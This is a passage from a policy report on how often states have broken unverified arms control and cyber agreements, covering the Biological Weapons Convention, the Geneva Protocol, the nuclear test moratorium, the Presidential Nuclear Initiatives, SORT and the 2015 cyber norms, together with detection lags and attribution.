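Iraq's conduct after June 1991 is graded "disputed" because it is arguable whether keeping a disguised but idle production plant broke the convention's central prohibition. Iraq appears to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, but it kept its main production plant, Al Hakam, disguised as an animal feed factory. UN inspectors had unusually wide powers, which came from the ceasefire and not from the BWC. They suspected a weapons programme from their first biological inspection in August 1991, but Iraq did not admit making biological agents until July 1995, after they had traced imports of far more growth medium than its hospitals could have used. It admitted filling weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

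### What the United States alleges now

The State Department's 2025 report, which covers 2024, accuses two parties of running offensive biological weapons programmes.

It says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it. Its public evidence includes costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists turned viruses into weapons. It also cites Russia's annual declarations, which report "nothing new to declare" and have never mentioned the military's biological sites. The American finding has become firmer over time. *Annual Compliance Report*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, notes that the State Department's 2012 report called it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations. By 2021 the department asserted that Russia had an offensive programme. A Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman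 dismissed that year's report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

North Korea joined the convention in 1987. According to the State Department, the country has a national offensive programme, can edit genes with CRISPR, and may be able to deliver germs with sprayers or poison pens. North Korea has filed one declaration, in 1990, in which it stated that it had nothing to report. It denies having biological weapons. In 2015, when an American analyst suggested that a plant Kim Jong Un had visited could make anthrax, the government said that the plant made pesticide and invited members of Congress to come and see it.

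The findings on China and Iran are weaker. The State Department says that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s and has not shown that it destroyed the programme. China joined the convention in 1984, so if the dates are right it was in breach for several years. China maintains that it has never had biological weapons. The State Department is also concerned about Iran's research into toxins, but concedes that American officials struggle to tell permitted work from prohibited work there. Iran has told other parties that it has no biodefence programme but that it has carried out some defensive studies.

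These charges may be true, but the public evidence for them is thin. UNIDIR wrote in 2019 that no independently verified public reporting showed that any state was maintaining an offensive programme. In 2002 the American government was also confident that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, but its own investigators found none after the invasion.

A newer allegation concerns the killing of one person, Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in February 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands said that samples from him contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. They accused Russia of breaching both the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention in FCDO's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026). Russia denies it, and its spokeswoman said she would comment once the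 test results were public, according to Rediff's *Was rare frog toxin behind Putin critic Alexey Navalny's jail death?* (2026).

In the table, Russia's alleged programme and the Navalny poisoning count as a continuation of the Soviet case, because Russia took over the Soviet Union's membership. They would make that violation longer but would not add a new one to the count.

| Case | Breach began | Became known | How | Evidence | What followed |
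|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | March 1975 | January 1984 | US intelligence; later, defectors | Established | Admission in 1992; visits that stopped short of military sites |
| The same case, continued by Russia | 1992 | 1993 | US intelligence; toxin samples in 2026 | Alleged | Western sanctions |
| South Africa | 1981 | 1998 | Documents and hearings after a change of government | Established | Programme already closed |
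| Iraq, after ratification | June 1991 | August 1991; admitted 1995 | UN inspectors | Disputed | Plant demolished in 1996 |
| North Korea | 1987 | 1990s | Foreign intelligence | Alleged | No investigation under the BWC |
| China | 1984 | 1993 | US intelligence | Alleged | No investigation under the BWC |

### The protocol of 2001

In 1994 the parties set up a group to negotiate a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would let members check on one another. By 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a 210-page draft. The draft required governments to declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept routine visits to them. It also allowed any party to request a short-notice investigation of a suspect site, an alleged attack or a strange outbreak of disease. All 56 participating countries had to agree.

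The Bush administration reviewed the draft, listed 37 serious problems and rejected it. American officials argued that inspections would not stop a determined cheat, who could hide forbidden work or clean up before inspectors arrived. They also said that inspections would expose American biodefence research and companies' trade secrets, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Supporters replied that the draft struck a reasonable balance between access and secrecy. Tucker adds that its drafters never expected it to detect violations as reliably as nuclear or chemical inspections do. They wanted to make cheating more complicated and therefore less attractive. The deterrence threshold supports this reply to some extent, but only if the visits would have raised the chance of detection more than trivially.

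The Soviet and South African cases suggest that the protocol would have worked better against large programmes than small ones. Biopreparat needed dozens of large plants, many of which the government would have had to declare under the protocol, and the 1991 visitors grew more suspicious after seeing inside just four institutes. A small laboratory like South Africa's could probably have passed for ordinary research. The protocol might have made another programme the size of Biopreparat very hard to hide, but it might have done little to stop a government from making poisons for assassinations.

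Tóth saw no point in continuing without the United States, which had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the chairman suspended the meeting for a year to keep it from failing outright.

### Complaints, declarations and the present talks

Without a protocol, parties have had to rely on the consultations and complaints that the treaty already allowed. In 1997, Cuba accused the United States of spreading an insect that had ravaged its potato crop, and called for a meeting of the members. UNIDIR reports that both governments were satisfied with how the meeting went, though it reached no verdict.

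Russia used the same procedure in 2022, claiming that the United States was funding biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The UN's disarmament chief had already told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such weapons programmes. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, says that none of the parties supported the accusation when they met in September. Russia then made the first formal complaint to the Security Council in the treaty's history and asked for an investigation. In November, only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. SIPRI describes Russia's claims about Western "biolabs" as a long-running disinformation campaign. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, says that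 Russia also accused Germany in May 2026 of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. It says that Germany's failure to file a declaration this year reinforced the suspicion, but a missing declaration is very weak evidence of a weapons programme.

For decades most parties did not file these declarations. NTI counted 48 for 2016, when the treaty had about 175 members. In 2024 more than 110 of the 186 parties filed, or about 59 per cent, according to the State Department. The declarations that are filed may still be incomplete. China has filed every year since 1989 but has never mentioned the weapons programme that the United States says it had.

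In 2022 the parties agreed to discuss verification again, for the first time in two decades, and set up a working group to propose ways of strengthening the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account by the independent analyst Richard Guthrie, reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report by the end of the group's August 2026 session in Geneva. The talks are further from producing an inspectorate than that figure suggests, because the draft would set up another group to discuss possible verification arrangements, and delegates still disagreed over whether those could be legally binding. The United States questioned the wording on legally binding arrangements, while Russia and Iran had objected to other parts of the draft in recent sessions.

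The working group decides by consensus, so any one party can block the whole report. Its final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without agreement.

### Did the ban restrain anyone?

Despite these failures, biological weapons remain rare. UNIDIR estimates that about 25 states had an offensive programme in the past century, and most of those programmes were small and short-lived. Guthrie notes that the weapons never spread as widely as many commentators feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit.

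Tucker wrote around 2002 that the number of countries that had or were actively seeking biological weapons had risen from five to roughly a dozen since the treaty entered into force. By 2025 the State Department was accusing only two parties of having current programmes. Some of that decline is probably real, but the earlier estimates may have been too high, as the mistake about Iraq suggests.

It is harder to say how much of the restraint the treaty caused. The United States gave up its biological weapons before the convention existed, and many members never had a reason to want them. Still, the ban changed how would-be violators had to behave. The Soviet Union spent heavily to hide its programme inside a civilian industry, and no government today openly claims to have biological weapons. Secrecy makes an arsenal less useful, because a government can't threaten an enemy with weapons it denies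 having.

The number of known violators is also a minimum, because outsiders identified many past programmes only after they had ended, as UNIDIR points out. But even if there were four undiscovered programmes for each of the two that the United States alleges, 176 of the 186 parties would still be complying with the ban.

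## What happened under other arms agreements without inspection?

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how closely anyone checks compliance. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all, not even self-reporting or a forum for raising doubts. They call such agreements fragile, but they did not count how often states had broken them. Some of these agreements failed as badly as the Biological Weapons Convention, while others have no known breach.

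### Poison gas and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol lets states make and own the weapons it forbids them to use. Many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate if an enemy used gas first. Between two armed parties, it was therefore a promise not to use gas first, and each side enforced it with its own stock of gas.

Italy ratified the protocol in 1928 and invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. That December its aircraft began dropping mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers. Ethiopia protested to the League of Nations within about a week, and foreign Red Cross doctors treated the burns. Italian officials either denied using gas or defended it as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, and the defence ministry did not admit it until 1996. The League had already imposed trade sanctions over the invasion, but they did not cover oil. It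 added no penalty for the gas and lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won.

Iraq, a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, used mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983. Iran complained to the United Nations that November and later flew some of its wounded to European hospitals, where doctors could examine them. The protocol gave nobody the power to investigate, so the UN Secretary-General sent a team of specialists on his own authority. In March 1984 they reported that Iran had suffered attacks with mustard gas and tabun, a nerve agent. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons that month but did not name Iraq until 1986. Iraq went on using gas until the war ended in 1988.

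In neither case did secrecy protect the violator for long. A gas attack leaves casualties, and the victims' government has every reason to publicise them. But quick discovery did not stop Italy or Iraq, and a small change to the deterrence model shows why. The threshold worked out earlier assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the gain from cheating. On a battlefield the gain comes at once, and the attacker keeps it whether or not anyone finds out. Cheating is then worth

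g − pc,

so even when discovery is certain (p = 1), it pays whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. For Italy and Iraq the penalty was small. Ethiopia had no gas, and Iran could do little to reply in kind. In the Second World War, by contrast, Britain and Germany both held large stocks of gas and neither used it in battle against the other. Fear of retaliation probably did more to restrain them than the protocol did.

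Japan used gas in China from 1937, but it did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1970, so its attacks don't count as violations by a party.

Battlefield use is harder to establish when the victims are far from doctors and journalists. In 1981 the US government accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia, where refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described a "yellow rain" falling from aircraft. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a review he wrote as a US assistant secretary of state, notes that the US compliance report of 1985 listed the Geneva Protocol among the agreements the Soviet Union had broken. Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots were full of pollen and matched the droppings of wild bees. A UN inquiry reached no firm conclusion. The charge is graded "disputed", and it is legally doubtful because Laos had not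 joined the protocol at the time.

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The Americans and British stopped testing as the talks opened, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more explosions in early November. Each side had made only a conditional public statement, and there was no treaty. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. That December President Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to test but would announce any resumption first.

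France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960, so Moscow could argue that the Western powers had already resumed testing. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and did so two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing underground on 15 September.

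American officials felt cheated, because the Soviet Union must have spent months preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. But it had not tested in secret while claiming to have stopped, so the episode is better classed as an abrupt exit than as a hidden violation. Counting it as one would exaggerate how often states cheat when nobody inspects them. It does show that a promise without a notice period can end almost overnight.

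The moratorium also left unclear how large an explosion had to be to count as a test. In 1960 and 1961 scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments that released nuclear energy equal to less than a pound of high explosive. The American government did not regard these as nuclear tests.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

Tactical nuclear weapons are shorter-range weapons meant for use in battle, such as artillery shells, depth charges and bombs. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons. He also promised to remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines and to cut the stockpile of air-dropped bombs by about two thirds. Mikhail Gorbachev matched most of these promises eight days later. Boris Yeltsin repeated Gorbachev's pledges for Russia in early 1992 and promised somewhat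 deeper cuts in air-launched weapons.

These statements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs). They had no legal force and did not provide for inspections or data exchanges. Sokov and Potter note in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that Gorbachev also proposed a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons. The United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

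Both governments had their own reasons to get rid of the weapons. The American Joint Staff had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. Moscow worried about losing control of warheads in the outlying republics. Sokov and Potter recount that a nationalist movement in Azerbaijan tried to seize some in the early 1990s. Neither government thought it had time to negotiate a treaty.

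The United States planned to finish its cuts by 1998 but took until 2003, apparently because it lacked money and the capacity to dismantle warheads quickly. Russia missed its own deadline of 2000. In spring 2004 Russian diplomats said that their country had cut its tactical arsenal by 75 per cent and had almost completed the work. Six months later Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, which it called a gesture of "goodwill". The cuts continued, and in 2007 the general in charge of Russia's warheads said that the country had finished eliminating those for ground-launched weapons, the only category still incomplete in 2004. If he was right, Russia completed its promised cuts two or three years after saying it was not bound to make them.

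Sokov and Potter estimate that the two countries together removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a deeper reduction than any treaty has achieved. The Russian part of that total is uncertain because Moscow never published a starting figure, so "75 per cent" could describe many different numbers of warheads. By one unofficial estimate, the Soviet Union had almost 22,000 tactical weapons in 1991, which would have left about 5,000 in the early 2000s, including many awaiting dismantlement.

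The two governments also disagreed about what they had promised when both said that some naval weapons would go into "central storage". The Americans took this to mean sites far from the ships, while the Russians meant any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, even one at a naval base. Inspectors might have exposed the disagreement early, but they could not have settled it without an agreed definition.

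American officials have long accused Russia of not completely fulfilling its pledges. Ford cites a colleague who said so in 2006 and the 2020 compliance report, which was the first to make the charge in its unclassified version. In that report, American officials objected that Russia was keeping missile systems for its ground forces that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, although it had promised to eliminate the nuclear warheads for such systems. But a missile's ability to carry a nuclear warhead doesn't prove that a warhead exists for it. Sokov and Potter saw no reason in 2018 to think that Russia had deployed these systems with nuclear warheads, though they could not rule it out.

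The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) still had a chapter on the initiatives. The 2025 edition has none, though it notes that some findings may appear only in secret annexes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, an American commander put Russia's tactical arsenal at "up to 2,000 warheads" in March 2026, while the Federation of American Scientists estimates 1,477. Both figures would mean a huge fall since 1991, but they don't settle the accusation, which concerns the ground forces' share of the warheads. The case is graded "alleged", and it doesn't count as a treaty violation because the initiatives were political promises.

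A political promise should in principle be easier to abandon than a treaty. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* describes binding treaties as the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively hard to leave. Russia disowned the initiatives with a single statement, but in 2018 its foreign ministry declared them "fully relevant" again. Russia's arsenal seems to have kept shrinking through both changes in its stated position.

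### Promises that asked for little

The Seabed Treaty, in force since 1972, bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Parties may observe one another's activities there and take their suspicions to the Security Council, but few have the equipment to search the deep ocean. No government appears to have accused another of a breach. The treaty does not cover submarines, which can do almost everything a seabed missile could do and can also move to avoid attack, so neither superpower gave up a weapon it badly wanted.

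The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, known as SORT or the Moscow Treaty, covered much more important weapons. The United States and Russia agreed to reduce their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sokov and Potter write that President George W. Bush intended to make the cuts anyway and wanted no formal agreement, while Vladimir Putin wanted a binding treaty. They compromised on a very short treaty with no verification provisions. Inspections under START I, an earlier treaty on long-range weapons, continued until December 2009, so each side still had a good view of the other's forces for most of the time SORT was in force.

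Ford lists SORT among the agreements that Russia kept. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, includes it among American–Russian treaties that the two sides are widely considered to have mostly obeyed. But SORT's limit was to apply only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire, and New START replaced the treaty in February 2011. The limit never took effect, so neither country could have broken it. Counting SORT as a success would therefore overstate how well states comply with unverified treaties.

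| Case | Breach began | Became known | How | Evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Geneva Protocol | December 1935 | December 1935 | Ethiopian protest; Red Cross doctors | Established | No added penalty |
| Iraq, Geneva Protocol | 1983 | November 1983 | Iranian complaint; UN specialists | Established | UN condemnation; attacks continued to 1988 |
| Soviet Union, "yellow rain" | 1970s, if at all | 1981 | Refugees' accounts; American samples | Disputed | Inconclusive UN inquiry |
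| Soviet Union, test moratorium | No secret breach; tests from 1 September 1961 | 30 August 1961 | Soviet announcement | Open exit | United States resumed testing |
| Russia, PNIs | No public date | 2006 | American assessments | Alleged | No penalty; Russia reaffirmed the pledge in 2018 |
| Seabed Treaty | None known | – | – | – | Still in force |
| SORT | None possible | – | – | – | Replaced in 2011 |

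### Temptation and visibility

None of these agreements had inspectors of its own, so the lack of inspectors cannot explain why some held and others failed. How much governments wanted what the agreements restricted explains more of the difference. Italy and Iraq wanted an advantage in a war they were already fighting, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological programme because its leaders thought the weapons valuable. The Seabed Treaty and SORT required governments to give up little that they wanted.

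How visible a breach is affects how soon it is discovered. Outsiders learned of the gas attacks in Ethiopia within days and of those in Iran within months, but Washington took almost nine years to formally accuse Moscow over the Soviet biological programme. A government that knows others will see its tests may prefer to leave openly, as Moscow did in 1961. A clean record is weaker evidence of compliance when a breach would be hard to see. Nobody has searched the ocean floor for missiles, so confidence in the Seabed Treaty rests mostly on the belief that states have little reason to put them there.

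This reasoning risks being circular, because after a violation it is easy to decide that the temptation must have been strong. Evidence from before the outcome is more convincing. The Joint Staff gave its advice on artillery shells before George H. W. Bush's 1991 announcement, and George W. Bush had decided on the SORT cuts before he signed the treaty.

Washington and Moscow were eager to discard tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, but the temptation to keep them has grown since. The Congressional Research Service notes that Russia now describes its own as a counterweight to NATO's superior conventional forces. Russia has refused to negotiate limits on them, and no inspector can check how many it has kept. In February 2026, as Liang reported, a senior American official called Russia's lead in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage".

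## Have states kept their promises about cyber operations?

Governments break into foreign computer networks to spy, to steal from companies and sometimes to cut off power or destroy data. No arms control treaty limits these operations, but in 2015 governments made two sets of promises to restrain them. The United States and China renounced one kind of theft, and experts from 20 countries agreed on voluntary rules that the UN General Assembly then endorsed. Neither set of promises provided for inspectors, and the governments accused of breaking them deny it.

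### The promises of 2015

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their promise on 25 September. According to The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Whether a theft broke the promise therefore depended on its motive. A Chinese agency could still steal the design of an American fighter jet for China's air force without breaking the promise, and American agencies could still spy on Chinese companies for national security reasons.

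The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, open a hotline and hold high-level talks twice a year. Officials at the talks would review how quickly each side had answered these requests, but they had no right to examine the other side's computers. China's delegation was to include the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service that American prosecutors later linked to the theft of trade secrets. Obama threatened sanctions against hackers who persisted (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*).

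In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), experts including Americans, Chinese and Russians set out 11 "norms". Under one, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, "contrary to its obligations under international law", that intentionally damages critical infrastructure (such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals) or impairs the services it provides. Under others, states should not attack one another's computer emergency teams or knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful attacks.

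The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2019) explains that the norms are "voluntary" in the sense that each state alone decides whether to follow them. The UN General Assembly welcomed the norms without a vote. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, found no state on record explicitly opposing them in the UN talks of 2021–25.

### Fewer Chinese break-ins

The best public measurement of Chinese behaviour around the time of the Obama–Xi promise comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye. It covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or working for China's interests, from early 2013 to mid-2016. FireEye counted 262 compromises, meaning cases in which a group got into a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries.

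The data came from FireEye's investigations of break-ins and from the security products and services it sold. The company had 3,100 customers in 67 countries (Weedon, 2015, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*), so it could observe a wide range of activity, but what it saw depended on who its customers were.

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that break-ins had fallen by 90 per cent in two years, and that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise. But FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Break-ins dipped further just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

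Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups still got into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Comparing that number with the original 72 would exaggerate the decline, because the larger figure covers more than three years. FireEye described ten episodes from the later period. In one, intruders at an American technology company gathered files on navigation software, probably to copy them out. In another, three groups broke into four companies that made semiconductors or chemicals used to make them, but analysts saw no theft. FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave the network in any of the ten episodes, and a break-in without theft might not breach the promise.

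### Why the numbers fell

The decline began before the promise, so the promise can't have started it, though it may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards. FireEye also saw no coordinated change in how the active groups worked. Such a change would have been a likely sign of a single order from Beijing.

Fear of punishment fits the timing better. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyber attacks, and by that September newspapers were reporting that he might use them against China. In terms of the deterrence threshold, security companies had made detection more likely, and the United States was now raising the penalty. China also made its promise under the threat of sanctions, so it is hard to separate the effect of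 the promise from the effect of the threat.

Xi was meanwhile reorganising the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. This may have stopped some hackers from working for private profit. The main reorganisation of military cyber units came in December 2015, too late to explain the start of the decline, but the anti-corruption campaign had begun earlier.

The hackers may also have become harder to catch, a possibility that Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) raised. One group that FireEye followed replaced its tools after a public report exposed them, and some of the new ones could evade detection. But to explain all of a 90 per cent fall in detected break-ins, better concealment would have had to make detection ten times less likely. If it had only halved the chance of detection, the true number of break-ins would still have fallen by 80 per cent.

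Some groups moved to other targets. Kurt Baumgartner, a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky, told Reuters that one group had stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics. Such a shift would have kept the promise to Washington but done little to protect anyone else.

On this evidence, the fall was probably real, and American pressure probably contributed to it. FireEye's analysts attributed the fall to Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and saw the promise as one event in a longer change.

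### American charges and Chinese denials

In a March 2018 memorandum, the US president stated that China was conducting and supporting thefts from American companies' networks (Federal Register, 2018). He directed officials to act on tariffs in response to this and other trade complaints. That November, the US Trade Representative reported that the attacks were growing more intense and sophisticated, according to IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft*.

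A month later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with belonging to a hacking group known as APT10. The group allegedly broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave it a way into their clients in at least a dozen countries. The U.S. Department of Justice said the two had worked with a regional bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the alleged activity violated China's 2015 commitment. Britain agreed and accused China of breaking promises to Britain and the G20 group of large economies as well, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

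Prosecutors alleged a Chinese hacking campaign that ran from about 2006 to 2018. If they were right, the ministry's hackers may never have stopped, even as the army's did less, though people often describe this as a resumption. The breach would then date from September 2015, and the detection lag, measured to the March 2018 memorandum, would be about two and a half years.

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of inventing the charges and said the government had never supported the theft of trade secrets. It had answered the Trade Representative's November report by pointing to a white paper that said China "firmly protects" intellectual property. No court had tested the evidence in the APT10 case when the charges were announced, because neither defendant was in custody. Rosenstein's public argument about motive was indirect. He noted that many victims worked in industries that China's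 "Made in China 2025" plan had singled out for development, but several of those industries also matter to armed forces. The case's grade is therefore "alleged". Like the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, it concerns a political promise, not a treaty.

### Attacks on infrastructure

The General Assembly adopted its resolution on the UN norms on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and switched off substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Ukraine blamed Russia within a week. A year later, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv.

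In June 2017 hackers hid destructive software, called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, over NotPetya and the Ukrainian blackouts.

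An hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. It also cut remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May. In December 2025 hackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and tried to wipe computers at a plant that heated homes for almost half a million customers, but the power and heat stayed on. In January 2026 Poland's prime minister said the evidence pointed to groups tied to Russian intelligence.

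| Case | Breach began | Became known | How | Evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, trade-secrets promise | September 2015, if the charges are right | March 2018 | US investigations | Alleged | Tariffs; criminal charges |
| Russia, Ukrainian grid | December 2015 | December 2015 | Blackout; Ukrainian accusation | Alleged | Sanctions and criminal charges in 2020 |
| The same case, NotPetya | June 2017 | July 2017 | Ukrainian accusation; forensic work | Alleged | Sanctions from 2018; criminal charges |
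| The same case, Viasat | February 2022 | May 2022 | Joint attribution | Alleged | Joint condemnation |
| The same case, Polish energy | December 2025 | January 2026 | Polish investigation | Alleged | Public accusation |

Russia denies all of this. The evidence that Russia was behind NotPetya and the Ukrainian blackouts is much stronger than "alleged" may suggest, but no neutral international body has ruled on who was responsible. The Russian operations count as one continuing case.

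Other campaigns fall outside the infrastructure norm or are borderline cases. In February 2024 American agencies said that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of energy, water and transport organisations, in some cases for at least five years, so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. But the norm covers damage and impairment, and the group had apparently caused neither. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries described Chinese intrusions into telephone companies worldwide. Those looked like espionage, which the norms do not forbid. China denies both accusations.

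### Why there is no reliable violation rate

The infrastructure norm mostly repeats existing law, because it applies only to acts "contrary to" a state's legal obligations. The experts added that the norms were not meant to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allowed. Governments disagree about what the law allows, especially in war. Russia could argue that the Viasat network was a legitimate military target because Ukrainian forces used it, even though the invasion itself was illegal.

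To check the promise about trade secrets, an investigator would have to know why a government wanted the data. FireEye's analysts found that stolen navigation technology could serve military and commercial purposes equally well, and they could not tell which purpose the theft served without seeing how the thief used the technology. Investigators checking promises about the use of AI models would face the same difficulty.

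The choice of denominator matters even more here than for treaties. If Russia is counted as the only violator of the infrastructure norm, the rate is 1 in 193 UN members, or 0.5 per cent. Most of those states probably couldn't black out a foreign city with a cyber attack. If 20 of them could, the rate among capable states would be 5 per cent, but there is no agreed list of which states are capable. The numerator is just as uncertain. Iran blames Israel for cyber attacks on its petrol stations and steelworks, and in October 2025 China accused the United States of hacking the centre that keeps its national time. A count based on Western governments' statements would leave out such accusations, and accepting every accusation would include some false ones.

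No one keeps a register of attempted attacks either. Companies hide break-ins, and failed attacks often go unnoticed, so anyone trying to correct for unseen violations would have little data to work from. The UN process only asks governments to report voluntarily on how they are carrying out the norms. Russia submitted a review of how its laws complied with the norms, but other governments could learn nothing from it about what Russia's hackers were doing.

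Kastelic describes a long dispute over whether the rules should be binding. Russia, Cuba and others want binding rules because they consider voluntary norms ineffective, while several Western governments reply that states are not complying with the norms they already have. Both sides have taken the dispute to a permanent UN forum that begins work in 2026. A binding treaty would make the legal duty clearer, but investigators would still have to identify the attacker.

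### Attribution in place of inspection

Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, has become the main substitute for inspection. Private companies do much of this work. Their customers let them into the damaged networks, where they can compare the intruders' tools, servers, language settings and working hours with those from earlier attacks. They can also publish technical details for rivals to check. FireEye says that its analysts never find a "smoking gun" and must build a case from many small clues, some of which an attacker could have planted.

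These clues may identify a group without showing who gave it orders. FireEye's 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and its analysts doubted that Beijing directed them all to the same degree. Even careful investigators can disagree about which group carried out an attack when their evidence points to the same country. After the attack on Poland, the government's computer emergency team linked it to hackers associated with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while ESET, a Slovak security company, saw similarities to the work of GRU hackers.

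Governments can add intercepted messages and human sources, which sometimes let them name individual officers. They can also impose penalties. But they keep much of their evidence secret, choose when to accuse, and have little reason to expose their allies or themselves. A joint statement by a dozen governments may rest on intelligence from only one or two of them, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to the strength of the case. The UN experts said accusations "should be substantiated", and that tracing an attack to a country's territory might not be enough to blame its government.

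An inspectorate with agreed rights could question officials and examine records inside the accused state, and it could visit before anyone complained. Attribution usually starts after a victim notices something wrong, so it works much better for blackouts than for theft that is hard to notice. Attribution also cannot show that a government is complying, since investigators see only the attacks that someone has found.

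Even quick and convincing attribution deters little if the penalty is small, as with the gas attacks in Ethiopia and Iran. In Axios' *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations* (2018), FireEye analyst Ben Read predicted that an indictment might pause Chinese operations but probably wouldn't stop them. The attack on Viasat came 16 months after the United States charged the six GRU officers.

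## How much can be checked from outside a country's borders?

Missiles, radars and nuclear explosions are much easier to observe from abroad than computer break-ins. The first agreements to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons depended on this. From 1972 until the late 1980s, the two governments used national technical means to check compliance, and neither let the other's inspectors into its missile bases.

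### What the instruments can see

By the mid-1980s, American satellites could photograph objects as small as four inches across and identify objects of about four feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Analysts could count missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on runways. Other satellites detected the heat of missile launches, and radars tracked the warheads on test flights. Listening posts recorded telemetry, the radio signals that carry data on a missile's performance to its engineers. Foreign analysts could use these signals to estimate the missile's weight and the size of its payload.

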